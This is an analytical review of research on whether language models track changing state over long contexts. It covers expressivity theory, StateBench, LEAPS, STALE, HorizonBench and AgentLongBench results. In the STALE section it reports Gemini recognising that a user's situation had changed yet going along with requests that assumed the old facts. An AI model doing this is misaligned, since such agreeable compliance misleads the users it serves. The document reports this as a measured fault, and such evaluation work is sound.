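Idealised attention averages only over the positions that match best, and such assumptions can reverse a result. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), Hahn showed in 2020 that constant-depth transformers cannot compute parity, which is the light-switch problem. Hahn's proof used a stricter kind of attention, in which each position reads from only one place. The eight-layer construction avoids that restriction by averaging. The upper limits on what log-precision transformers can compute may also be too high. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists as a conjecture that TC0 contains problems no log-precision transformer can express.

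Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent model that reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, stored as a grid of numbers. For each token, it erases some of what it has stored under one key and writes a new value there. The write strength β sets how much it erases. At β = 1, the new value completely overwrites the old one. The unrestricted version allows β up to 2, and at β = 2 the erasing step can swap two rows of the grid.

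The restricted version, with β no higher than 1, can solve some self-referential problems because of rounding. In an example from the StateBench paper, repeating one update, rounded to the nearest 25th, moves the memory from (9, 8) to (10, 7) and back, so it works like a light switch. An earlier proof that such a model can't do this assumed exact arithmetic.

The table's limits apply to one model that must work at every length. A deployed model has a maximum length and dozens of layers, so it could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Sixteen rounds of this would cover 64,000 swaps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to follow swaps and found that they consistently learned one of two methods, one of which closely resembles this pairing scheme. So the theory doesn't show that current models must fail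 at the lengths agents work with. It does show why retrieval scores are such weak evidence about the harder levels, since a model can do the first two levels with one layer of lookups but can't follow a swap through lookups alone, however many it makes.

### Writing the steps down

Everything above concerns a model that answers immediately after reading. If the model writes out its reasoning first, each token it writes joins the context for the next pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the reasoning. A model that writes down all five values after every swap only has to apply one swap to the latest list, which turns the swap problem into a series of small overwriting problems. An agent gets the same benefit without writing anything if a tool returns the new total with each stock change.

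The reasoning has to be fairly long to help. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that constant-depth threshold circuits can still do the same computation if the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input length. There are few enough possible texts of that length for a circuit to try them all in parallel and check whether any is a valid derivation. The proof doesn't show how much longer the reasoning must be.

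Writing every state is certainly enough, but for 64,000 swaps of five variables it takes 320,000 tokens, even at one token per value with no punctuation. Writing only the two values that changed reduces this to 128,000 tokens, plus the variable names, but the model must then look back for the latest value of each variable. It could also work through several swaps between entries without writing them down, at a greater risk of error.

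Mistakes also accumulate, because each written state depends on the one before. If a model gets 99.99% of steps right and its errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without an error about 90% of the time, and 64,000 steps about 0.2% of the time.

### Small models trained on each level

A model that could represent a solution won't necessarily learn it. To test this, StateBench generates programs that mix swaps with overwrites and derives three easier versions of each. The first replaces every swap with an addition that gives the same value, and the second replaces it with a line that writes the value directly. In the third, the write-once version, every line repeats the variable's starting value. All four versions have the same number of variables, the same number of distinct values, and assignments in the same places, so a difference in scores reflects the kind of update.

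They trained models of 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. Transformers learned the write-once and overwriting problems at the training lengths, but their performance fell on longer sequences. Transformers without a built-in encoding of position got worse as soon as the sequences were longer than those in training, while those with RoPE, a common encoding, lasted to about ten times the training length. Transformers never fully learned the swap problem, even at the training lengths.

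Gated DeltaNet models were perfect at every length on all levels except swaps. On swaps, they were perfect at the training lengths. At longer lengths, the unrestricted version kept working up to roughly ten times the training length, while the restricted version failed immediately. Hybrids of the two designs behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

The ranking of designs matches the theory fairly well, but the details don't. Any of these transformers could in principle solve write-once problems at every length, but the trained ones didn't. The unrestricted Gated DeltaNet could in principle follow any number of swaps. Learning a method that works on longer texts is evidently a separate difficulty, and at this small scale it limited the models well before expressivity did.

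The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. Changing the first line of the overwriting program above doesn't affect the output, because a later line replaces it, while changing any line of the self-referential program does. In StateBench, the median average sensitivity is 0.08 for write-once and overwriting problems and about 0.75 for the other two levels. Even among swap problems, models did worse on the more sensitive ones. Sorting the training data from low to high sensitivity hardly helped.

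### Olmo 3 and the frontier models

The researchers tested two released versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model from the Allen Institute for AI, neither of which was trained specifically on StateBench. One was a transformer and the other a hybrid that includes Gated DeltaNet layers. The models had to pick the right final state from five candidates. Both did well on write-once problems, reached only about 90% on overwriting and got worse with length. On swaps they did no better than guessing at any length. The researchers wrote each problem in six formats and reported only the best result, so these figures are generous.

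The formats express the same updates in different ways. To copy one variable's value to another, the RULER version states that the special magic number for one word becomes the number currently assigned to another word, while the spreadsheet version says to copy one cell's contents into another. Other versions use program code, painted cubes, people moving between rooms and status lights. Models did much better with the RULER format than with the spreadsheet. Small models scored nearly perfectly on write-once problems in RULER's wording but close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet edits, and the 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer sequences in RULER's format.

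This weakens RULER as evidence about agents, regardless of how hard its questions are, because agents read file listings, database rows and edit confirmations, which look more like the spreadsheet. Some of the gap may come from RULER's repeated, oddly worded sentences, which stand out from the surrounding essay text, but the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. It also covers only open base models, so the effect on frontier models could be smaller.

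Four frontier models released in September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final state. All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems, but fell to chance on self-referential updates and swaps when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. That is very roughly 400 to 5,000 assignments, judging by typical prompt sizes in StateBench.

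The two easier levels serve as a control. The models handled overwriting in texts built the same way, so neither length nor trouble finding the lines can explain the whole drop. Near-ceiling retrieval and near-zero computation, from the same models on matched problems, are about the clearest support a fixed text could give the computation claim. It is less clear why the models failed. These are reasoning models, which could in principle have written out every state, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish a model that lost count from one that stopped short of the tens of thousands of tokens needed.

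### How much of an agent's work is overwriting?

If agents mostly deal with values that get overwritten, the frontier results are encouraging, and a retrieval test with outdated entries would be a fair proxy for state tracking. Much of what agents do fits this description. When they set a ticket's status, change a configuration value or replace a file, the latest write is the current state.

Other routine actions don't fit. Inserting two lines near the top of a file changes the number of every line below, which is a self-referential update. Renaming a file or copying one over another is assignment by reference, which the hierarchy groups with swaps. But an agent would have to make hundreds of such changes, all affecting the answer to one question, to reach the lengths at which the frontier models failed.

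The StateBench paper argues that code often needs the harder levels. It measures the sensitivity of each function in CruxEval, a collection of Python functions with set inputs and expected outputs, and finds clusters at both extremes. In word problems, sensitivity grows as fast as length only when the problem goes beyond overwriting, so the paper takes the cluster of highly sensitive functions as a sign that real code also goes beyond overwriting.

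The inference is less certain than the measurement. The mathematical link concerns how sensitivity grows as one type of problem gets longer, but a single short function can score high even if it never overwrites a value. For example, a function that sets three variables once each and returns all three is sensitive at every step. The paper leaves open where such overwrites arise in natural data and how much they matter there.

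Models can also fail when new information simply overwrites old. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, gave models logs of permissions that people grant, withdraw and reinstate, and asked whether a service may act now. A later event overwrites an earlier one unless it comes from a lower-ranking source, and permissions can also expire. Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 72% to 86% correctly after 8 or 16 events but only 48% to 55% after 256, where guessing would score 50%. A reasoning model with 120 billion parameters scored 95% at 256 events and 87% at 1,024.

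Adding more changes to the permission in question barely affected the performance of the two models that Guo and Guo tested for this, but adding events about other permissions or lengthening the log reduced it. Most of the loss therefore came from surrounding text, the same problem that Chroma found with needles, so a model's difficulty with a changing state can come partly from length. Guo and Guo also point out that none of their theorems limits a reader who sees the whole log in order.

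Similarity search can pass every needle test and still fail when later events overwrite earlier ones, because systems that select log lines by content have a provable limit. Suppose a permission has alternated between granted and withdrawn over m events, and a search system passes b log lines to a reader, choosing them without regard to order. Swapping the last two events reverses the right answer, but the reader has little chance of noticing unless the system happened to select one of them. The average error over the two histories is at least 1/2 − b/(m − 1). With 10 lines out of 101 events, the average error is at least 40%, however capable the reader.

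### Whether models keep a running state

You can't tell from an accuracy score how a model arrives at its answer. It might update a table as it reads, or it might wait for the question and then gather whatever seems relevant. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal workings to find out which they do in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Their texts describe seven boxes with objects in them, then say which objects are added, removed or moved. The model has to complete a sentence about what one box contains, without writing any reasoning first.

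Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a fact off a model's internal numbers. At the point where CodeLlama 13B was about to answer, probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, against a chance level of about 50%. Probes for where each mentioned object was, across all seven boxes, stayed below 30%, against a chance level of about 12%. The model collected the relevant pieces of information in parallel once the text specified which box the question was about. It had evidently not kept a full table of where every object was, and it didn't work through the changes one after another in successive layers, since earlier states of the box didn't show up in earlier layers.

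This differs from the pairing method that Li and colleagues found in models trained on swaps. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the wording. Their texts name each object when it moves, so a model can do much of the tracking by finding mentions of the object, whereas the description of a swap doesn't name the objects being swapped.

Gathering works well for additions: the model finds the objects that the text ties to the box. Removals are cruder. The model marks the removed object with a kind of tag that makes it less likely to appear in the answer, and the tag ignores which box the object came from. From this, Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of mistake and then tested for them. The figures show how often the model wrongly left the object out:

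| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it; the hat is in another box | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag inside the model restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag caused those failures. Erasing the tag worked less well when the object had come back, probably because the model must then also get the order of events right.

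These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and the larger one made almost no errors with the returning peach, so the exact failures may not carry over to newer models. Probes can also miss information that a model stores in a form they can't detect. Still, these situations are ordinary for an agent, which may delete a file from one folder while another folder holds a file of the same name. The original box test could not expose the flaw because each object in it exists only once, so a model that treats an object removed from one box as gone from every box still gets the right answer.

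## Tests on fixed texts where the answer must be worked out

StateBench found that frontier models fail on long lists of abstract updates. LEAPS, which Yen and colleagues at Princeton and the trading firm Jane Street released in October 2026, adds tasks closer to an agent's work, such as following a codebase through a series of edits. The tested models don't produce these texts, so the results bear on the computation claim but not the own-actions claim.

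Yen and colleagues divide long-context ability into recall (their word for retrieval), state tracking and pattern learning. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. Unlike state tracking, it should get easier as the text grows, because there are more examples.

### Six state-tracking tasks

LEAPS has six tasks for state tracking and six for pattern learning. For most of them, Yen and colleagues worked out a naive baseline, which is the score someone would get by making a reasonable guess after losing track.

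| Task | What the text describes | What the model has to give | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | Swaps of cups on 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls | Where the balls on one table are | Random positions (about 20%) |
| Coins | Coins added to, removed from and piles swapped on 100 tables with five piles each | The number of coins in three piles | The opening counts |
| Orderbook | Orders to buy and sell shares, and cancellations | What a new order would trade, and at what price | The quantity and price in the question |
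| ML Dev | Commands run so far in several projects to train AI models | A valid next command for one project | None |
| Code Tracking | A project's files and later edits to them | Three to five changed lines in their final form | The original lines (0%) |
| Commit Re-ordering | A series of edits with two neighbours swapped | Which two | A random pair |

In Orderbook, ten simulated traders deal in one kind of share. Each order gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If a waiting order on the other side fits, the two trade immediately. Anything left over waits until someone takes it or its owner cancels it. The text lists the orders and cancellations but not the trades, so the model has to work those out itself. Here is a short example with invented orders:

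| Line in the text | Sell orders now waiting (not in the text) |
|---|---|
| Ana sells 30 at 101 | 30 at 101 |
| Ben sells 50 at 103 | 30 at 101, 50 at 103 |
| Cai buys 20 at 102 | 10 at 101, 50 at 103 |
| Dee sells 15 at 102 | 10 at 101, 15 at 102, 50 at 103 |
| Ben cancels | 10 at 101, 15 at 102 |

A new order to buy 40 shares at up to 103 would get only 25, 10 at 101 and 15 at 102, for an average price of 101.6. Someone who overlooked Cai's purchase would think all 40 were available. The naive baseline repeats the question's figures, 40 shares at 103. LEAPS would score that answer 46% on this question, because it gives partial credit for close answers.

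To build a Code Tracking question, Yen and colleagues choose one of 38 open-source projects and a month from January to May 2026. They fill the first fifth of the text with the project's files as of its first commit (a saved set of changes) that month. The rest holds the commits that followed, each with a message and a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. They then pick a few lines that differ between the starting and final versions, and the model must write out the final version exactly.

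A diff contains the new lines in full, so if one commit wrote all the lines in question and no later commit changed them, the answer is in the text. The model then only has to find the latest diff that changed those lines, which is overwriting in StateBench's terms. A program could do Commit Re-ordering without keeping any running state, by checking neighbouring commits for one that edits a line before the next one adds it. ML Dev mostly requires checking which of a project's required commands are already in the log. Only Cups, Coins and Orderbook consistently require a result that the text doesn't state.

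### Scores from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens

Yen and colleagues ran all 30 models on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and five commercial models on 512,000 tokens as well. They measured recall with three of RULER's needle tasks and a similar lookup task from HELMET. The table shows a selection. The state-tracking figures are averages over the six tasks, in standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths.

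| Model | Recall at 8,000 | Recall at 128,000 | State tracking at 8,000 | State tracking at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | 2.04 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 100.0% | 99.1% | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| Kimi Linear, instruction-tuned | 99.2% | 98.4% | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, base | 95.9% | 98.1% | 0.46 | −0.20 |
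| Qwen3.5 35B, reasoning | 98.2% | 93.8% | 0.97 | −0.93 |
| Naive baseline | | | −0.16 | −0.40 |

The commercial models' recall was close to the maximum even at 512,000 tokens, the only length for which Yen and colleagues report it. The three in the table had nearly equal state-tracking scores at 8,000 tokens, but their scores were far apart at 128,000. Gemma and Kimi Linear found almost every needle at 128,000 tokens but tracked state about as well as the naive baseline. Most models also got worse at learning patterns in long texts, even though those texts contained more examples.

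At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than the naive baselines on Cups, Coins and Orderbook, and sometimes did worse. The computation claim predicts this result, since these are the three tasks that can't be reduced to lookup. The comparison is rough, with only 50 examples per task. Errors also accumulate, so a model that handled 99% of the swaps correctly may still score little better than a guess.

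The naive baselines also revealed a flaw in an early version of Coins. It added and removed coins equally often, so the piles stayed near their opening counts and repeating those counts was a very good guess. Yen and colleagues fixed this by giving each pile its own tendency to grow or shrink.

They also tried two variants on a few models. Raising the share of swaps in Coins from 10% to 90% cut scores by as much as half in shorter texts, which fits the theory that swaps are harder than additions. At 128,000 tokens, models scored about 60% on both versions, below the baseline. Listing Orderbook's entries in reverse mostly changed scores by less than three points. Processing the orders one at a time should be much harder with the log reversed, so the models probably weren't doing that. Tang and colleagues' probes likewise suggested that models gather the relevant changes in parallel.

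### Whether state tracking is a separate ability

If state tracking is a separate ability, models' performance on one state-tracking task should correlate more strongly with their performance on other state-tracking tasks than with their performance on pattern-learning tasks. To test this, Yen and colleagues correlated the rankings of 23 models on every pair of LEAPS tasks at 96,000 tokens, leaving out open reasoning models.

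The state-tracking tasks other than Cups correlated moderately strongly with one another, but most of them also correlated strongly with pattern learning. ML Dev and Code Tracking, for example, had medium to strong correlations with chess, rock-paper-scissors, ranking papers by their reviews and forecasting world events. Yen and colleagues suggest that the two abilities may be intertwined. A simpler explanation is that some models are better at nearly everything, since the correlations don't control for general ability.

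Cups correlated only weakly with every other task. It may test something unusual, or it may be too hard for its scores to rank the models reliably. The average Cups score across all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens was 25.7%, not far above the 20% expected from random guessing. If most models are close to guessing, their order is mostly noise. With 23 models, a correlation also has to exceed roughly 0.4 to differ reliably from zero.

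The matrix covers only LEAPS's own tasks, so it doesn't show how well recall predicts state tracking. Recall could have predicted little among the stronger models anyway, because their scores were nearly the same.

### Limits on reasoning

Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, reasoning that many real applications are less structured and need a model to follow changes without code. An agent with a command line could count the coins with a short script, so these scores apply to agents that track the state themselves.

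The models also had limited room to reason. Reasoning models got about 16,000 extra tokens, and commercial models with an effort setting ran at medium. This token budget should be enough for Cups if a model works efficiently. Assuming one swap takes 15 tokens to describe, a 128,000-token text contains about 8,500 swaps, and only about 85 of them involve the table in the question. But many models stepped through the operations by brute force and ran out of tokens before they answered. One Qwen model's reasoning broke off in the middle of swap 817.

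Reasoning made some models worse. Qwen3.5 35B did better with reasoning than without it at 8,000 tokens, but much worse at 128,000. Part of the reason is that a reasoning model that never reaches an answer earns nothing, while a base model answers immediately and may earn partial credit for a guess.

Yen and colleagues tested whether the budget was too small by varying it between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 helped in some cases, but beyond that, scores levelled off and a few fell. So a moderately larger budget doesn't fix the problem, though a much larger one might, because even 32,000 tokens are too few to copy out every swap in a long text. With 128,000-token texts, the text and the reasoning together also exceeded many models' context windows. Qwen3 8B scored zero at that length even on recall, so its state-tracking score there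 doesn't show how well it tracks state.

Output limits can't explain all the failures. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, most of them moving items among 16 slots, and asked what the slots now held. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus answered 18. When a snapshot stated the current contents, both answered all 40 correctly. Without the snapshot, nine of Opus's responses hit the output limit, but in another 13 it finished its reasoning and gave a wrong answer.

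In a smaller trial, Guo and colleagues made some operations take effect only when confirmed on a later line. In one log, a proposal to move parcels round four slots appeared at line 876 and was confirmed at line 1007, so the model had to apply the move to the slots' contents at line 1007. Opus got 12 of 17 such logs right, compared with 16 of 17 when each effect was stated where it happened. Seventeen logs are too few to show much, but agents often face such delays, for instance when a queued job finishes long after they submitted it.

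The stronger models in the same study had far less trouble when each new value simply replaced the previous one. When a variable had 256 earlier values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. StateBench also found that newer models did better when values were overwritten than when they had to be computed.

Scores can also depend on whether the question comes before or after the text, because a transformer can't revise its representation of earlier text after processing later text. If a Cups question comes first and identifies the table, the model has only three balls to follow. If the question comes last, the model has to follow all 300 or find the relevant swaps afterwards. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) proves a worst-case version of this for a reader that processes the text once with limited memory. If the state takes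 b bits to write down, a reader given the starting state first needs b bits of memory. A reader given it last may need b × 2^b bits, because it has to store the result of every possible starting state. For b = 10, the requirements are 10 bits and 10,240 bits.

Real models can look back at the text, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but the order still matters in practice. Zou and Tang collected a model's reasoning from five attempts at a problem, then had it read the problem again with that reasoning either before or after the long text. In GraphWalks problems of about 256,000 tokens, the model had to list every node that links to a given one. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 29.2% of the answers exactly right on the first reading, 43.0% with its reasoning placed after the text and 81.8% with it placed before. This task is closer to lookup than to state tracking, and LEAPS might not show as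 large a gain. Still, a score from one reading can considerably understate what a model can work out. An agent like Codex appends to its context, so its notes normally come after the text they are about, which is the less helpful position.

### Changes that the text only implies

Even when the text announces each change, as in all the tests so far, a model can answer with the old value instead of the new one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. The statements always included the newest version of the fact being tested. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of that fact cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% in one model and to 87.8% in the other. The outdated facts were often true in reality and the new ones false, so knowledge from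 training may have made the models more likely to give the old answer.

Often the context doesn't state that something has changed. If an agent restarts a server, for example, a login session recorded earlier in its context may no longer be valid. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such changes in conversations. It has 400 scenarios, each hidden in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. In some, a later remark is about the same fact as an earlier one, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the later remark is about something else that affects the earlier fact, as when a user who cycles to work mentions breaking a leg.

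Chao and colleagues put three questions to the model about each scenario. With the cyclist, they might ask whether the user still commutes by bike, request a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day, or ask for a commuting plan for the week. A second model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table shows the best model tested and, for comparison, GPT-5.4:

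| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Request that assumes it does | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Request that depends on the current fact | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini's overall score of 55.2% combines quite different failures. In most of the Seattle-type scenarios, Gemini recognised the change when asked directly, then went along with a request that ignored it. It had worked out the state, though going along with the request is still a serious fault in an assistant. The direct question is the better measure of state tracking, and the two models differ enormously on it. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a model is supposed to infer from a bark scorpion in a user's boot that the user no longer lives in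 Portland, but the user could be travelling.

Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a system that stores notes on past conversations and retrieves them when needed. It retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions but still got 56.1% of those wrong. When the remark came in, LightMem usually retrieved the old fact alongside it, but it marked only 3.3% of those old facts for updating. When a new remark arrives, the team's prototype, CUPMEM, decides which earlier notes it invalidates. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini came from rejecting false assumptions, and it did worse than Gemini on requests that merely depended on the current fact.

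Models can also do badly on other tests of this kind, even with the full text in context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that the best model that read the full transcript on StateMemBench was GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, which scored 27.7%.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that separates the difficulty of inferring a change from the difficulty of a long text, which the earlier results don't do. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about simulated users, each with a six-month conversation history averaging about 163,000 tokens. A life event changes what a user wants, but the conversation about the event never states the new preference. For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. Later conversations may reflect the new preference, and one of the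 wrong options usually matches the old preference.

For 200 questions, Li and colleagues removed everything except the relevant conversations, leaving a median of 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, down from 28.5% on the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, down from 63.5%. Adding one sentence that stated the change the models had to infer raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The main obstacle for these two models was therefore making the inference, and better retrieval wouldn't have helped. This supports the computation claim, although drawing a conclusion about a person is quite different from applying thousands of swaps.

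The benchmark's low absolute scores are harder to interpret. The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8%, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history. On average, models were 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty did not come from the changes. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

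The right answer is also somewhat uncertain. In 86.7% of 60 cases, a majority of the human annotators who saw the old preference and the conversation about the event chose the intended new preference, so it can usually be inferred, but not always. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the events these people had planned substantially changed their related preferences. An assistant that stuck to the old preference after every such event would usually be right about those people, but it would be wrong on the 59% of HorizonBench questions where the preference has changed.

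## Questions about recorded agent runs

The texts in the previous tests describe swaps, share orders, code edits or conversations. In a recorded-trajectory benchmark, the tested model answers questions about the log of an agent run in which it took no part. AgentLongBench, one such benchmark, shows how models handle long stretches of machine-written tool output, which few other tests cover.

### The guessing game

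The logs record a game in which a player has to identify a hidden item. Each item has a unique set of attributes, such as its type, abilities, generation and base stat total. In half of the benchmark, the items are Pokémon. After a wrong guess, the game lists all the guessed item's attributes, marks each one as right or wrong, and adds "too high" or "too low" for numbers. The player can also call a search tool that lists every item meeting certain conditions.

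In one log that Fang and colleagues print, the player guesses Seedot. The game rejects the guess but confirms that the hidden item is a Grass type. The player then searches for, among other things, Grass types from the third generation with base stats above 220, Seedot's own total. With only six items in the game, the search would go like this (the codes are invented):

| Condition | Items that meet it | The same items, masked |
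|---|---|---|
| Type is Grass | Bulbasaur, Lileep, Seedot, Treecko | Item_41, Item_08, Item_84, Item_29 |
| Base stats above 220 | Bulbasaur, Lileep, Mudkip, Pikachu, Treecko | Item_41, Item_08, Item_63, Item_17, Item_29 |
| Generation is 3 | Lileep, Mudkip, Seedot, Treecko | Item_08, Item_63, Item_84, Item_29 |
| All three | Lileep, Treecko | Item_08, Item_29 |

The player's next guess is Lileep. In the real log, the first three lists contain more than 1,100 names between them.

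The benchmark has two formats for the tool's output. In the verbose format, the tool returns a separate list for each condition, and the player must find the overlap. In the concise format, it returns only the overlap, which is the last row of the table. Concise rounds are much shorter, so it takes hundreds of them to make a log as long as one with far fewer verbose rounds.

The other half of the benchmark replaces all names and attributes with codes, so models can't use what they already know about Pokémon. Two naming schemes and two formats make four versions. Each version has 200 questions at each of eight lengths from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, for a total of 6,400 across all four.

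### Eight kinds of question

| Task | What the model has to give | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Count Frequency (tool) | How often an item appears in one round's tool results | One named round |
| Find Duplicates | Whether an item appears in the tool results of both of two rounds | Two named rounds |
| Find Target Offsets | The two items listed right after a given item | One named round |
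| Count Correctness | How many attributes one guess got right | One named round |
| Weighted Summation | The difference between two rounds' scores, with set points for each attribute | Two named rounds |
| Count Frequency (feedback) | How often an attribute value appears in the game's feedback | The whole log |
| Find Round with Largest Value | The round whose feedback has the highest value for an attribute | The whole log |
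| Intersection | The item that fits all the tool results | The whole log if concise, one round if verbose |

For the first five tasks, a program could jump to the rounds named in the question and count or compare their contents. Most of the tasks require some computation, because the count, score or overlap isn't written in the log. But none of the tasks involves a fact that stops being true. The hidden item stays the same throughout a game, so feedback from the first round is still correct in the last, and shuffling the rounds wouldn't change the answer to an Intersection question.

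The player's knowledge changes during the game, but the state of the game, meaning what is true at a given moment, hardly changes. The set of possible items shrinks, and an item that one result rules out stays ruled out. In StateBench's hierarchy this is a write-once problem, the easiest of the four levels. Fang and colleagues say AgentLongBench requires "precise state tracking", but it has nothing like the warehouse's stock count or a file that an agent edits and later restores.

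### Scores by model and length

Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, along with open models from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. They ran the commercial models on logs of up to 1 million tokens, and Grok on up to 2 million. Grok's average score stayed above 50 even at 2 million tokens. Gemini and GPT-4.1 scored well on the shortest logs but declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens. At 1 million, Gemini scored below 40 and GPT-4.1 below 30. The open models scored lower on the shortest logs and close to zero at 1 million.

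Find Target Offsets was among the hardest tasks, although a model only has to find a name in a single list from a known round and copy the next two names. Part of the decline in the averages therefore comes from trouble with exact lookup in dense lists. RULERv2 similarly found that open models had trouble with basic copying. The eight tasks include no plain needle test, so the claim that these models are "adept at static retrieval" has to rest on other benchmarks.

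The most striking result is on Intersection questions, where GPT-4.1 got roughly 30–40% right on the shorter logs with real names, but nearly every model scored close to zero with masked names. Each version has only 50 Intersection questions per length, so a score of 35% has a standard error of about seven points, but a drop this large across nearly all models is far too large to be noise.

Fang and colleagues conclude that models had relied on prior knowledge of Pokémon. This is plausible because a model that remembers Lileep as a third-generation Grass type can use the feedback to make a reasonable guess without comparing any lists. Its score with real names therefore overstates how well it combined the evidence.

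Masking also makes items easier to confuse, because codes such as Item_29 and Item_92 look more alike than Lileep and Treecko. In RULER, filling the haystack with near-identical keys lowered scores even when the task was pure retrieval. Invented names that look nothing like each other would remove the prior knowledge without adding this confusion. The near-zero scores show that models couldn't combine long lists of codes, but without that comparison we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the codes themselves.

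These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not hold for current models. The newer frontier models in StateBench did well on write-once problems even in long texts. If Intersection is hard only because of the logic, current models should do much better on it. If they still fail, the number of names is the more likely cause.

### Why the memory systems did worse

Fang and colleagues also tried four systems that store the log outside the context and pass selected parts to the model. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds stored passages that resemble the question. A-Mem writes linked notes, Mem0 extracts facts, and MemoryOS sorts material into short-term and longer-term stores. All four used the same open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write the answers.

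At most lengths, the plain model did better when it read the log itself. MemoryOS led slightly at 32,000 tokens, then fell behind quickly. RAG's scores stayed steady as the logs grew, but were much lower.

The retrieval limit explains much of this. Each system retrieved only five pieces of text per question, while an Intersection question on a concise log may depend on hundreds of rounds. If a system leaves out the one result that excludes Treecko, the model cannot rule Treecko out. Guo and Guo's theorem about permission logs describes a similar limit, where a capable reader fails because the selection left out the deciding lines. The systems also ran with their public default settings, and Fang and colleagues suspect that general-purpose extractors mishandle structured tool output. The result is good evidence against putting an off-the-shelf chat memory between an agent and its log, but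 not against using a system that can search as often as it needs to.

### Adequate context length

What makes one question harder than another in logs of the same length? Fang and colleagues propose a measure called adequate context length, the number of tokens a reader has to go through to assemble the evidence for an answer. For a question about one round's feedback, it might be a few hundred tokens. For a question about verbose tool results, it includes the long lists. They report averages for GPT-4.1 on logs of 128,000 tokens:

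| Format | Question is about | Adequate context length | GPT-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Game feedback | 535.8 tokens | 68.2% |
| Concise | Game feedback | 2,044.1 tokens | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool results | 3,040.8 tokens | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool results | 11,439.6 tokens | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls with every increase in the measure. But with only four points, this pattern would occur by chance one time in 24. The rows also differ in the type of task. Questions about feedback require counting, scoring and finding a maximum, while questions about tool results require matching names and positions in lists. GPT-4.1 may be worse at matching.

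Comparing rows about the same source avoids that problem and leaves two comparisons. In both, the measure rises by a factor of about 3.8 from one format to the other, while accuracy drops by 21 points for feedback and 11 for tool results. Within the concise format, the measure is only 50% higher for tool results than for feedback, yet accuracy is also 11 points lower. So the number of tokens can't be the only thing that affects accuracy. Each percentage is based on at most 150 questions, which gives a standard error of around four points or more, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain too.

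The two formats also differ in the number of rounds. Fang and colleagues attribute the better feedback scores in verbose logs partly to there being fewer rounds to follow, which is a different explanation for the same 21-point difference. A cleaner test would use one task, such as Find Duplicates, and lengthen the lists while keeping the number of rounds constant.

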